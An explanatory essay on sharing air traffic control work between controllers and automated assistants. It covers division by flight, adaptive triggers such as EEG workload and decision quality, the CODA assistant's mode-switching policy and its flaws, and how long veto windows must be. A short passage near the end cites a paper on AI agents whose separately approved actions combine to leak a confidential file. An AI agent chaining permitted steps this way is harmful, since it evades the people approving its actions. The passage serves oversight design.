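When an assistant does one step of a longer job, the operator has to understand its result before starting the next step. De Rooij's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, describes this as a serial arrangement. To judge a proposed solution to a conflict, a controller may need to do the same analysis as before, or a longer one. De Rooij compares this to supervising a trainee, whose every action an experienced controller has to watch.

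The alternative is to divide the work by flight. The assistant handles some aircraft completely and the controller handles the rest. Only one of them then has authority over each aircraft, and the two can work in parallel. De Rooij points to similar choices in transport. Adaptive cruise control shares the driving with a person, and it may brake for the vehicle ahead just as the driver is about to overtake. Driverless trains have run for decades without this problem, often on their own tracks.

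A Swedish digital tower assistant is a small example of this approach. One controller can use cameras to run two small airports from a remote centre. But when one airport is busy, an aircraft approaching the other may have to circle until the controller has time for it. In *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues describe an assistant, DiTA, that guides such an aircraft through the whole approach and landing.

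The controller reviews the route beforehand and can adjust how far the aircraft may stray from it. DiTA then issues the expected clearances at the right moments. It ignores small deviations and asks the pilot to correct larger ones. DiTA sends the aircraft into a holding pattern and notifies the controller if the aircraft strays further still or if something is on the runway.

CODA's conditions would forbid this, because a landing clearance is safety-critical. DiTA may still need little supervision, since the sky around the aircraft is otherwise empty and nothing the controller does at the other airport changes what DiTA should do. The aircraft can also stay in the holding pattern until the controller can deal with a problem, which lengthens the neglect time in fan-out terms.

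Five experienced Swedish controllers tried DiTA in a simulator, once with a normal landing and once with an obstacle on the runway. A member of the research team triggered the assistant's actions from a keyboard, so the study could show what controllers wanted from such a tool but not whether software could do the job. All five handed the approach over to DiTA, some only after several reminders, and let it continue up to the final clearance to land.

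They wanted DiTA to follow a fixed procedure and report its progress, not solve problems creatively. That should make supervision easier, because someone who knows the procedure only has to check whether the flight is still following it. Lundin Palmerius and colleagues did not measure how much work this monitoring took.

### Sharing the sky at Maastricht

Most controllers have no empty airspace to set aside for the assistant's aircraft. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany, wants to divide flights within the same airspace. Under its ARGOS project, automation would handle simple flights completely while controllers keep the complex ones.

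As de Rooij describes the project, the Maastricht centre will start by having ARGOS suggest plans for every flight and wait for approval, which is closer to division by function. This stage is meant to build controllers' trust and test the system. Later, an algorithm will assign some flights to ARGOS, and controllers will be able to take them back. By 2024, Maastricht's controllers had received tools that help with any flight, such as menus that mark occupied levels and a display of conflict-free levels and headings. The evidence on sharing traffic between controllers and automation comes from simulations.

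In de Rooij's first experiment, six Maastricht controllers each worked the same 95-minute scenario with 104 flights and chose which flights to delegate to the automation. The automation kept the delegated flights apart from each other by changing their flight levels, but could not give them headings or shorter routes. The controller had to resolve any conflict between an automated flight and a manual one.

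The controllers held flights themselves for only 23% of the total flight time, yet they gave 51% of all the instructions. In 116 cases, a controller held a flight for no more than a minute before or after the automation had it. Often the controller wanted to give the flight a direct route, which the automation could not do. Some controllers also took flights back before a descent to avoid surprises. The automation's limits therefore brought back some of the serial tasks that dividing the work by flight should remove.

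Controllers rated their workload every three minutes, and their ratings were not significantly related to the share of flights they had delegated. Afterwards, most still felt that the automation had reduced their workload. The experiment could not show whether it had, because there was no run without automation and the controllers said their workload was low anyway, with relatively light traffic and no radio calls.

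All six controllers paid less attention to the automated flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. Paying less attention is how dividing the work by flight could save effort, but it also creates a risk. Only one mixed conflict developed far enough to set off a short-term alert. It surprised the controller, who had not noticed the automated aircraft emerging from "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue marked delegated flights).

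### Keeping interacting flights together

That surprise illustrates the main objection to dividing work by flight. The controller's aircraft and the automation's aircraft still share the same airspace, so to resolve a mixed conflict, the controller has to understand a flight they have largely stopped following.

Letting the automation resolve the conflict also creates problems. If it is allowed to move only the aircraft it controls, it may have to choose an inefficient solution. The controller may also be about to move the other aircraft, and the controller and the automation could keep reacting to each other's changes. The automation could instead propose a solution for the controller to approve, but then the controller has to check it.

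De Rooij prefers to avoid mixed conflicts by giving the same owner flights that are likely to interact, which requires a way to predict the interactions. In another experiment, 15 controllers looked at snapshots of traffic, rated how complex one flight was and marked the other aircraft that contributed to its complexity. Altitude was a strong guide to which aircraft they marked. Of 4,492 aircraft whose planned range of altitudes did not overlap with that flight's, controllers marked only 17, and none was marked by more than one controller.

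A statistical model that also used the predicted distance between the aircraft found 89% of the interactions that all the controllers considered relevant. Predicting how complex a flight would seem was much harder, and the model explained only about 16% of the variation in the complexity ratings. An algorithm can therefore identify likely interactions fairly well, but is less reliable at judging how demanding a flight will be.

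The thesis ends with a more realistic test, in which 14 controllers managed traffic in the airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg. The allocation was fixed, with roughly half the flights going to the automation. One version assigned flights by simple traffic streams, such as aircraft passing straight through or heading for a particular airport. The other tried to keep interacting flights together, either all with the controller or all with the automation. Controllers preferred the second version, which also brought small gains in efficiency.

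De Rooij also concludes that the automation must be able to give the same instructions as a controller and apply the same standing agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise it will handle its flights differently and create avoidable mixed conflicts. Handling a flight completely is a much larger role than CODA allows, because the assistant also has to keep the flight clear of other traffic. A designer who wants to keep all separation decisions with the controller can hand over only selected tasks on a flight.

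Interacting flights are probably harder to keep together in heavy traffic. An aircraft may interact with several others, each of which interacts with more, so fewer flights can go to the assistant without creating mixed conflicts. An adaptive assistant that waits for traffic to build up would be looking for isolated flights when they are hardest to find. Taking them before the peak might help, but the test used a fixed allocation, so it could not show this.

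## Choosing who changes the division of work, and on what signal

Once a designer has settled which tasks or flights can move between the operator and the automation, either the operator decides when they move (adaptable automation) or the system does (adaptive automation). Both take the operator's attention. An operator who manages every change has to manage the automation as well as the traffic. If the system makes the changes, the operator is spared that job but has to work with automation whose behaviour is harder to predict.

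Adaptable automation, in which the controller asks for help, can take about as much of the controller's time as adaptive automation, in which the system starts the change. Suppose a controller needs 5 seconds to decide that help is worthwhile and ask for it. When the system starts the change, the controller needs 2 seconds to read the notice, but one change in five is a surprise and takes another 15 seconds to understand, so the average is also 5 seconds. With these made-up figures, a quicker way to ask for help would favour adaptable automation, and fewer surprises would favour adaptive automation.

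Either way, it is better to make few changes that each cover a lot of work. In the earlier example, delegating a task saved 3 seconds. If the decision to delegate takes 5 seconds, delegating one task loses 2 seconds, but delegating ten tasks with a single decision saves 25.

### Delegating by plays

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that operators should be able to delegate to software as flexibly as managers delegate to staff, usually with some instructions but without dictating every step. They expect this to improve situation awareness, balance the workload better and make automation more acceptable.

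Their model is a sports team's playbook. The coach calls a play by name, and the players know what it involves and work out the details themselves. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions. The operator picks a type of mission, such as denying an enemy the use of an airfield. The software already has a model of what such a mission involves, so the operator only has to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software completes the plan or reports that it can't, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

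A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. An operator who wants more control can specify any part of it, down to single waypoints.

The software's authority can also vary within a play. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven levels, from full authority to none. In one example, an aircraft has to photograph a target. The software might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

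In one play, the assistant might handle transponder codes and routine transfers while the controller reroutes flights around a storm. One command would cover many tasks, and the change would not surprise anyone. The controller could also set a condition beforehand, such as starting the play when more than 15 aircraft are forecast. The system would then start the change, but on a signal the controller chose when there was time to think.

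So far, the case for plays is mostly an argument supported by prototypes. The airfield example was a tool for planning on the ground before a mission, when people have more time than in a busy sector. If no play fits the situation, the operator has to adjust one or do the work by hand.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation no more accurately when they could choose how much information it showed them than when the setting was fixed. People in the study controlled the amount of information, not the division of tasks, but the result suggests that designers shouldn't count control over settings as a benefit in itself.

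### When the operator is too busy to ask

The best argument for letting the system start the change is that operators who most need help may be least able to ask for it. To ask, they have to notice that they are falling behind, work out what to hand over and give the command, all when they have the least attention to spare.

Experienced controllers manage their own workload well most of the time. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research on how they do it. In quiet periods, controllers may watch a possible conflict develop before they act, while in busy periods they prefer solutions that need little monitoring afterwards. Under enough pressure, though, they may solve one conflict in a way that creates another. In one study cited in the review, controllers did this in half of the cases where they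 resolved a conflict after a short-term alert. A controller under that much pressure is unlikely to stop and think about the automation's settings.

Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 on people working with automation in industrially relevant settings. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when the person's state or an event triggered the change. These results are averages across many kinds of work, so they may not hold for air traffic control.

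IJtsma and colleagues summarise experiments, including one by David Kaber and Mica Endsley from 2004, in which a person and a computer took turns controlling a tracking task at fixed intervals. Switching more often improved performance but raised workload ratings, even though the timing was regular. A trigger that fires often may therefore improve performance but make the operator feel busier.

### What each trigger measures

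Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by how they change their behaviour and by what triggers the change. The choice of trigger matters because each kind has its own typical errors.

| Trigger | What it measures | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | The number of aircraft, their density and their converging paths, now or in a forecast | Ignores how well this particular controller is coping; forecasts can be wrong |
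| Task load | Pending tasks and logged actions | Misses planning that leaves no trace; counts tasks the controller is delaying on purpose |
| Performance | Speed or accuracy, in the job itself or in a second task | Reacts only after performance has dropped; the cause may not be workload |
| Decision quality | Whether the operator's decisions create new problems | Mistakes one step of a longer plan for an error |
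| Physiology | Bodily signals that vary with workload, stress or fatigue | Gives a noisy signal, or a slow one after smoothing; can confuse different states |
| The operator's request | The operator's own judgement | Comes late, or never, if the operator is overloaded or drowsy |

Traffic is the easiest signal to measure because the control centre already has the data, and a forecast can give several minutes' warning. But the same traffic may be harder for one controller than for another.

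Performance is closer to what the designer cares about. O'Hara and Higgins, in a research letter for the US nuclear regulator, list poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers. But if the system waits for performance to drop, help comes late. The help can also interfere with the measurement, as the table of aircraft did in the radar-game experiment by Kaber and colleagues.

Bodily signals are available continuously and don't require a second task, but they still need interpreting. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues report that three former controllers consulted before the Toulouse workshops thought that some stress made controllers more efficient, so a sign of stress was not immediately a reason to step in.

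### A trigger from brain activity

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, 2016) tested a physiological trigger at ENAC with twelve student controllers who were finishing three years of training. Electrodes on the students' scalps recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). When mental work gets harder, the theta rhythm tends to strengthen at the front of the head and the alpha rhythm tends to weaken further back.

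The software learned each student's pattern from three minutes each of easy and hard traffic. It then calculated a workload index, averaged it over 30 seconds and switched on the help whenever the average passed that student's threshold.

The help changed the display but left every task with the student. It hid noncritical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the sector. It also highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and used an animated box to make collision alerts more noticeable.

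Each student worked two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive help and one without. The first five minutes were easy and the last five were hard. The help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic (p = 0.04, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there was no real effect). The workload index was lower in the scenario with help during hard traffic (p = 0.04) and about the same during easy traffic. Students also completed actions on the interface faster with the help (p = 0.045), but the drop in their own workload ratings was not significant (p = 0.068).

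The trigger responded to how hard the traffic was, but a count of aircraft might have done that too. The experiment compared the help only with no help at all, so it can't show whether the brain signal was a better trigger than traffic level or a button press. The evidence for lower workload is also partly circular, because the same index switched on the help and measured its effect. With only twelve students and several p-values just under 0.05, the findings could easily change in a larger study.

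During calibration, the software distinguished easy traffic from hard about 75% of the time. Averaging over 30 seconds removes some noise but adds a delay. If the underlying index suddenly jumped from low to high, the average would take about 15 seconds to get halfway. A false alarm does little harm when it only changes the display temporarily, but if the same trigger moved tasks between the controller and the assistant, it would take work away from a controller who was coping well and add a handover to check.

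### A trigger from the controller's decisions

IJtsma and colleagues tried to prevent overload by catching decisions that would create more work later. Their software predicted how close each pair of aircraft would get. A pair was critical if it would lose the required five nautical miles of separation within about five minutes.

When a participant turned an aircraft to resolve a conflict, the software compared the number of critical pairs before and after. It also calculated how that number would have changed under four alternatives, turning either of the two conflicting aircraft left or right. If the participant's instruction added more critical pairs than the best alternative would have, the software counted it as "self-complicating".

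After a set number of these decisions, the software offered its own solutions for 30 seconds. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one before the software carried it out automatically.

Eighteen students and staff from Delft took part, all with some experience of simulated air traffic control but none professional controllers. The analysis left out two who performed much worse than the others. Everyone worked the same 15-minute traffic scenario four times at double speed, with the map rotated to disguise the repetition. The software offered no solutions in one run, and in the other three it offered them after one, two or three self-complicating decisions.

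The most sensitive setting, where a single such decision was enough, worked best for the traffic. The help was active 24% of the time on average. Participants created about eight extra conflicts per run, significantly fewer than without help or with the threshold at three. They also gave fewer heading instructions than in those two conditions, and had fewer short-term alerts than in any other condition. The software created only three extra conflicts when it handled the traffic alone.

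Their overall workload ratings did not improve in the same way and showed no clear pattern. With more help, mental demand seemed to fall slightly while effort and frustration rose, but these differences were not significant. Participants gave fewer instructions to aircraft but had to click to accept or reject the software's solutions, so the total number of actions stayed about the same.

Participants accepted about 85% of the solutions but often complained that the software interfered with their plans. "Sometimes I had another plan in my head," one wrote. Participants would knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting paths to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one again later. The software treated every instruction as final and counted the conflict as a mistake.

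The participants weren't always right. The only loss of separation in the experiment came after one of them rejected the software's solution. But professional controllers probably have more elaborate plans than students, so IJtsma and colleagues expect the frustration to be worse in real operations. Unless software gets better at inferring what a controller intends, they think it is more realistic to let the controller choose the level of support. They also suggest limiting adaptive help to bringing information together, which leaves the decisions with the controller.

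### CODA's policy, step by step

CODA combines several signals instead of relying on one. Veyrié and colleagues set out a policy that rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). A high mental-state rating means that the controller seems to have little capacity left and needs support. The system makes each rating twice, once for the present and once for the near future, and combines the two into a score:

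S = w_c × current + w_p × predicted

The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. A larger w_p makes the system act earlier but rely more on the forecast. The policy then takes the highest of the three scores:

S = max(S_traffic, S_task load, S_mental state)

The system compares this score with four thresholds, two for moving up through the modes and two for moving down. The mode changes only after the score has stayed beyond a threshold for a minimum time, called the dwell time. To switch to Proactive-Strong, in which the assistant takes over tasks without waiting for approval, the system also needs enough confidence in its estimate of the controller's mental state.

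In this example, the current rating has a weight of 0.4 and the predicted rating a weight of 0.6. These weights, and the thresholds and times below, are illustrative.

| Change of mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | Score of at least 2.0 for 20 seconds |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | Score of at least 2.5 for 20 seconds, and a reliable mental-state reading |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | Score of 2.0 or less for 60 seconds |
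| Proactive-Light to Manual | Score of 1.5 or less for 60 seconds |

A controller starts in Manual mode with light traffic, and the system predicts a rush. The current traffic rating is 1 and the predicted rating is 3, so the traffic score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. The next table shows how the rush unfolds, assuming the mental-state reading is reliable throughout.

| Time | Traffic, now and predicted | Traffic score | Task-load score | Mental-state score | Highest | Result |
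|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Low, high | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Proactive-Light at 0:20 |
| 2:00 | Medium, high | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | Proactive-Strong at 2:20 |
| 6:00 | High, medium | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | No change |
| 9:00 | Medium, low | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Proactive-Light at 10:00 |

If the timer restarts after each change, the system returns to Manual at 11:00.

Because of the forecast, the assistant first offered help while the traffic was still light. At 6:00, the score of 2.4 was too low to enter Proactive-Strong but high enough to stay there. Engineers call this gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving a mode hysteresis. With a single threshold of 2.5, the assistant would have started to withdraw while the traffic was at its heaviest, and a score near 2.5 could have switched the mode back and forth. Marsman and colleagues also wanted to avoid frequent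 changes so that controllers would have time to recognise each mode and adapt to it.

Proactive-Strong requires a reliable reading of the controller's mental state, but it does not depend on what that reading shows. If the system had been confident at 2:00 that the controller was coping easily, the traffic score would still have led to Proactive-Strong. In an example from Veyrié and colleagues, however, the system moves to this mode when traffic and task load are high and the controller also has little capacity left.

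### Quiet traffic and a drowsy controller

In an example night shift, traffic and task load are low and will stay low, so both score 1.0. The mental-state rating is high, now and in the forecast, and the reading is reliable, so it scores 3.0, the highest of the three. With the thresholds above, the system moves to Proactive-Light after 20 seconds and to Proactive-Strong 20 seconds later.

Changing the weights or the threshold won't prevent this. Two ratings of 3 give a score of 3 whatever the weights, because the weights add up to 1. No score can be higher than 3, so a threshold above 3 would stop the system from ever entering Proactive-Strong. As long as the system can enter that mode, a high enough mental-state score can trigger it without any contribution from traffic or task load.

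This contradicts the same paper's table explaining the three scores, where Veyrié and colleagues allow a high mental-state score to support more automation only when traffic or task load also shows demand. The formula can't express that condition because it takes the maximum, which lets any one score decide.

The assistant's limits still apply, so the rule would not let it make any decisions about separation. The rule could still do harm, because the mental-state score draws on estimates of drowsiness, fatigue and vigilance as well as workload and stress. An overloaded controller may need less to do, while a drowsy one in a quiet sector may need more to do or a break.

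If the high score comes from drowsiness, the assistant removes some of the few routine tasks the controller has left. This would make the controller less alert if monotony causes the decline in vigilance, as the underload account holds. On the overload account, less work could help, but a quiet sector has little work to remove. A drowsy controller may also miss the notice and fail to veto the change in time.

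The mode could then last for a long time, because the maximum stays high as long as the mental-state score does, and the system does not return the tasks while the maximum is high. Having less to do could also make the controller drowsier, which would keep the score up. This follows from the rule as printed, but nobody has tested it in operation.

CODA's earlier design work pointed towards a better answer. Marsman and colleagues treated overload and underload as different states. They wanted the system to interpret the controller's state in the context of the traffic, and the mode to counteract that state's negative effects. A single low-to-high score can't show which state to counteract if both raise it.

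Researchers have also studied vigilance as a separate signal. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) examines adaptive automation as a way to keep controllers in the loop when they work with highly automated systems. In the experiments in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, 14 professional Italian controllers worked in a simulator at a high and a reduced level of automation.

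If the system scored vigilance separately, it could leave the routine tasks with a drowsy controller and alert a supervisor. Controllers in CODA's workshops suggested such an alert for overload and fatigue.

### When the mental-state reading is missing

Sensors fail, and some controllers may not want to wear them. Under CODA's policy, the mental-state reading is optional. Without a reliable reading, the system uses only traffic and task load, and it can't move up to Proactive-Strong. Veyrié and colleagues describe what happens below that level in two ways, so the system's behavior there is less clear.

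In the main text, the safety policy determines whether the system can go as high as Proactive-Light or must stay in Manual. In the list of mode changes, the system switches from Proactive-Light to Manual when the reading becomes unavailable or unreliable, but it does not need a reading to switch from Manual to Proactive-Light.

Suppose the traffic score is 2.6 and there is no reading. After 20 seconds, the system moves up to Proactive-Light. If the missing reading then counts as a reason to leave that mode, the system drops back to Manual at once, waits 20 seconds and moves up again. It could do this about three times a minute, which is the kind of switching the thresholds and dwell times should prevent.

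A programmer could read "becomes unavailable" more narrowly, as only the moment the signal is lost. The system would then drop to Manual once and return to Proactive-Light 20 seconds later if traffic was still heavy. That is less disruptive, but a loose electrode during the busiest minutes would still interrupt the help for reasons unrelated to traffic. It could also take the system from Proactive-Strong through Proactive-Light to Manual almost immediately, since losing the signal triggers an exit from both modes.

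Dropping to Manual gives the controller full control, but in heavy traffic it also gives them more work without warning. Staying in Proactive-Light would avoid that sudden change and still require the controller to approve every takeover. Whichever the designer chooses, the written policy and the software need to match.

### Checking all 729 states

Three ratings for the present and three for the near future, each with three possible values, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Nobody could learn them all, so Veyrié and colleagues also compress them into a decision tree. Its branches check the ratings in turn and end in a recommendation to increase automation, decrease it or leave it alone, with a short explanation, such as that traffic is high or will soon be high. Designers and safety analysts can use the tree to inspect the policy before anyone uses it.

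Veyrié and colleagues also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what the system should do in particular situations. The team used the answers to examine and adjust the policy, not as proof that controllers would accept it.

Each path through the tree has at most four questions, so any one answer depends on at most four of the six ratings. This keeps the tree readable, but with the weights and thresholds from the worked example, a tree of this depth can't match the threshold rule in every state, because some combinations of ratings take six questions to settle. A designer who relied on the tree alone could therefore miss a fault in the rule.

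A computer can quickly run the rule on all 729 states. With the example's values, 386 of them (53%) score high enough to trigger Proactive-Strong, provided the state lasts and the mental-state reading is reliable. In 32 of these, including the night shift, traffic and task load are both too low even for Proactive-Light, and the mental-state score alone triggers the strongest mode. The counts are not probabilities, because some states will be much more common than others in practice, but a designer can use them to decide which states to examine.

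One possible repair is to require both a need for support and enough work for support to make a difference. For the step to Proactive-Strong, the system would use the lower of two numbers, the mental-state score and the higher of the traffic and task-load scores:

S_strong = min(S_mental state, max(S_traffic, S_task load))

On the night shift, this gives min(3.0, 1.0) = 1.0, so the assistant does not enter Proactive-Strong. The first step, to Proactive-Light, would need to depend only on traffic and task load. Otherwise, the assistant would still offer to take tasks from the drowsy controller.

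The number of states that lead to Proactive-Strong falls from 386 to 64. But a controller who seems to be coping in very heavy traffic will have to approve each takeover, and a noisy estimate of mental state now determines who gets the stronger help. In the rush from the worked example, the mental-state score never rose above 2.0, so the assistant would have stayed in Proactive-Light throughout.

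## Choosing between prior approval and a right of veto

CODA uses management by consent in Proactive-Light and management by exception in Proactive-Strong. A controller who considers each case properly does nearly the same work in both modes. The modes differ most when the controller is too busy to respond.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

Suppose the assistant is ready to take over a transponder code change.

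| Step | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The proposal can wait until the controller sees it | The controller must see the notice before the veto window closes |
| Read | Which flight, which task and why | The same, against the clock |
| Decide | Is this takeover right? | Is this takeover wrong? |
| Press | A button to approve each good proposal | A button to stop each bad takeover |
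| Do nothing | The task stays with the controller | The assistant takes the task |

Management by exception saves a controller little work unless they let notices pass unread. If 19 takeovers out of 20 are right, a controller who reads every notice presses a button once to veto instead of 19 times to approve, but still does all the reading and deciding.

If a busy controller misses a notice under consent, they are left with work the assistant could have done, whereas under exception the assistant does the work even in cases it gets wrong.

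The earlier figures were 12 seconds to do the task by hand and one mistake by the assistant in every twenty tasks. At those rates, letting the assistant go ahead when the person misses a notice saves time on average if a mistake takes less than 240 seconds (12 × 20) to correct. This favours a right of veto for many routine tasks, but not for any in which a mistake could be dangerous.

### What pilots preferred and what they missed

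In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots published in 2000, respondents strongly preferred management by consent (prior approval), most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception (a right of veto) when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of respondents at some point, by their own account, and many thought that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both.

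Low criticality is a good reason to accept management by exception. Time pressure is a weaker reason, because a pilot with no time to approve an action may have no time to veto it either.

Olson and Sarter, who also ran the survey, tested whether consent gives pilots the control they want from it. In their study, *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios, each with a different conflict, while responding to air traffic control clearances. In some scenarios the clearance contained incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automation implemented the clearance inappropriately.

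The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. A pilot can compare a proposed action with the one they had in mind, but has nothing to compare an unexpected extra action with. This is a reason to limit each approval a controller gives an assistant to the action the controller can see. If the controller approves a new transponder code, the assistant should not change the route as well.

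The experiment shows that requiring approval doesn't guarantee an informed decision. It tested only consent, so it doesn't show that pilots would have caught more with a veto.

### Consent and exception in drone control

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements directly in a 2002 experiment, which Cummings and Mitchell summarise in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. People supervised up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent (prior approval) or exception (a right of veto), with decision aids of varying quality. Consent produced the best situation awareness and performance, but Ruff and colleagues found no difference in a follow-up study in 2004.

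Cummings and Mitchell point out that both studies applied one level of automation to the whole job, from steering the drones to managing the mission. That makes it hard to tell which parts of the job benefited from consent.

Their own drone experiment included a version with the 30-second veto described earlier. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target and announced it in a chat window. An operator with the veto then had to connect that message with a notice in another part of the display. The notice showed only that a drone was about to arm or fire, so it could be accurate without showing that the target had been cancelled.

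Participants' drones destroyed eight wrong targets, seven in the harder session. The veto group made more of these errors than the groups with the timeline alone or the timeline with suggestions. But it also scored highest on questions about what was happening at the time, though that difference was only marginally significant. Cummings and Mitchell take this as evidence of complacency.

They may be right, but groups of three people are too small to settle it, and the number of wrong targets did not differ significantly between groups. The people who armed and fired by hand also made more of these errors, even though they had no automatic firing to rely on.

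In the harder session, operators performed worst with the version that made suggestions. Cummings and Mitchell contrast this with the good result for consent in 2002. Their version is a poor test of consent, though, because it suggested changes to the schedule and left the arming and firing to the operator, rather than preparing an action and waiting for permission to carry it out.

### How long the veto window has to be

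An operator can use a veto only if the whole response fits into the window:

time to notice + time to read + time to decide + time to press ≤ veto window

An early version of CODA's veto window lasted 5 seconds. Participants in the third workshop called this "much too short" and said that "10 is better, 15 even better". Only two controllers took part, and nobody timed their responses. Veyrié and colleagues concluded that the window should be longer, adjustable or both.

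An example with made-up times shows why 5 seconds could be too short.

| Step | Quiet sector | Busy sector |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 s | 7 s |
| Read | 1 s | 2 s |
| Decide | 1.5 s | 3 s |
| Press | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Total | 4 s | 13 s |

In the quiet sector, the controller has a second to spare. In the busy sector, the controller is in the middle of a radio exchange when the notice appears and looks at it 7 seconds later, 2 seconds after the 5-second window has closed. A 10-second window would still be 3 seconds too short, while a 15-second window would leave 2 seconds to spare.

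With the 5-second window, the busy controller has a veto but can't use it in practice. The system's log would show a takeover with no objection, just as it would if the controller had read the notice and agreed.

Proactive-Strong is meant for busy periods, so a designer should base the window on the slower response times in a busy sector rather than the average.

The 7 seconds in the example also assume that something draws the controller's attention to the notice. Suppose instead that the notice appears silently on an aircraft's label, and the controller looks at each label once every 30 seconds. After seeing the notice, they need 6 seconds to read it, decide and press the button. If the notice appears at a random moment, the chance that they can respond in time is:

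(window − 6) ÷ 30

This holds for windows between 6 and 36 seconds.

| Veto window | Chance of a timely response |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 0% |
| 10 s | 13% |
| 15 s | 30% |
| 36 s | 100% |

Even the 15 seconds the controllers preferred would usually be too short for someone relying on the normal scan to see the notice. A window that short needs a sound or a flash to draw the controller away from other work, so each notice becomes an interruption.

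### What a longer window costs

A longer window delays the help and gives the traffic more time to change. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in 15 seconds and almost five in 36. A takeover that made sense when the assistant announced it may no longer make sense when the window closes, so the assistant has to check the conditions again before acting.

Several veto windows can also be open at once. The average number open is the rate of new takeovers multiplied by the length of the window. If the assistant announces a takeover every 20 seconds, an average of 0.75 windows are open when each lasts 15 seconds, and three when each lasts a minute. A controller who tries to track three countdowns has taken on a second monitoring task.

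An approve button reduces the delay, since a controller who agrees with a takeover can end the objection period early. The assistant can also announce the takeover earlier. If it can predict that a routine transfer will be due in three minutes, it can give the controller a minute to object without delaying the transfer. This works only for predictable tasks, and the controller may have to reconsider if the forecast changes.

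### Reclaim and the commit point

The veto window matters less if the controller can still take the task back after it closes. This suggestion also came from the third workshop: "if CODA hasn't started ...you can still get it back." Veyrié and colleagues made it a rule that the controller can reclaim a task until the commit point, which they define as the moment the assistant starts to carry it out.

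Suppose the assistant announces a takeover at 0:00, the veto window closes at 0:10 and the assistant starts the task at 0:50. If the controller can reclaim the task until it starts, they have 50 seconds to prevent the action instead of 10. If the assistant starts as soon as the window closes, the right to reclaim adds no time. A designer therefore has to specify both the length of the window and the delay between its close and the start of the task.

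A longer task may have several commit points. An assistant handling the whole transfer of an aircraft to the next sector would pass one when it contacted that sector and another when it told the pilot to change frequency. A controller who took over between the two would need to know that the next sector was already expecting the aircraft.

### One decision for several tasks

Asking fewer questions also reduces the effort. CODA's prototype lets the controller apply one decision to several tasks for the same flight, or to several tasks of the same type.

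When ten tasks are grouped for approval, the controller can press once instead of ten times but still has ten tasks to check. If the assistant is wrong one time in twenty and the mistakes are independent, a group of ten contains at least one mistake about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The controller needs a way to remove one task from the group and approve the other nine. Otherwise, they have to accept a known mistake or lose the assistant's help on all ten tasks.

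Grouping can also make problems easier to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approving the actions of AI agents, points out that judging an action may require information from outside that action. An agent might ask to read a confidential file and later to send a message. Each request could look reasonable, but the two actions together would leak the file.

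A user who sees both steps in one plan is more likely to spot this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of a whole plan among the ways to interrupt users less often. But the agent may discover something halfway through and depart from the plan, so a new kind of action should still need a new decision.

### What each request interrupts

A request for approval takes time to answer and can also cause errors in the work it interrupts. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) reviews research on these effects. In one of Latorella's experiments, airline pilots flew descents and approaches in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747, and instructions from air traffic control interrupted their procedures. Interrupted procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors,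 and pilots failed to tune the radio to the tower frequency about 14% more often.

Those interruptions gave the pilots new work, so they were probably more disruptive than a request to approve a routine task. The effect also depends on the task being interrupted. In experiments by Speier and colleagues that the review describes, interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and worsened them on demanding ones. An approval request may therefore do little harm in quiet traffic and more in busy periods.

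McFarlane and Latorella distinguish four ways to time an interruption. The system can deliver it immediately, let the person choose when to deal with it, have software pick a suitable moment, or hold it until a set time.

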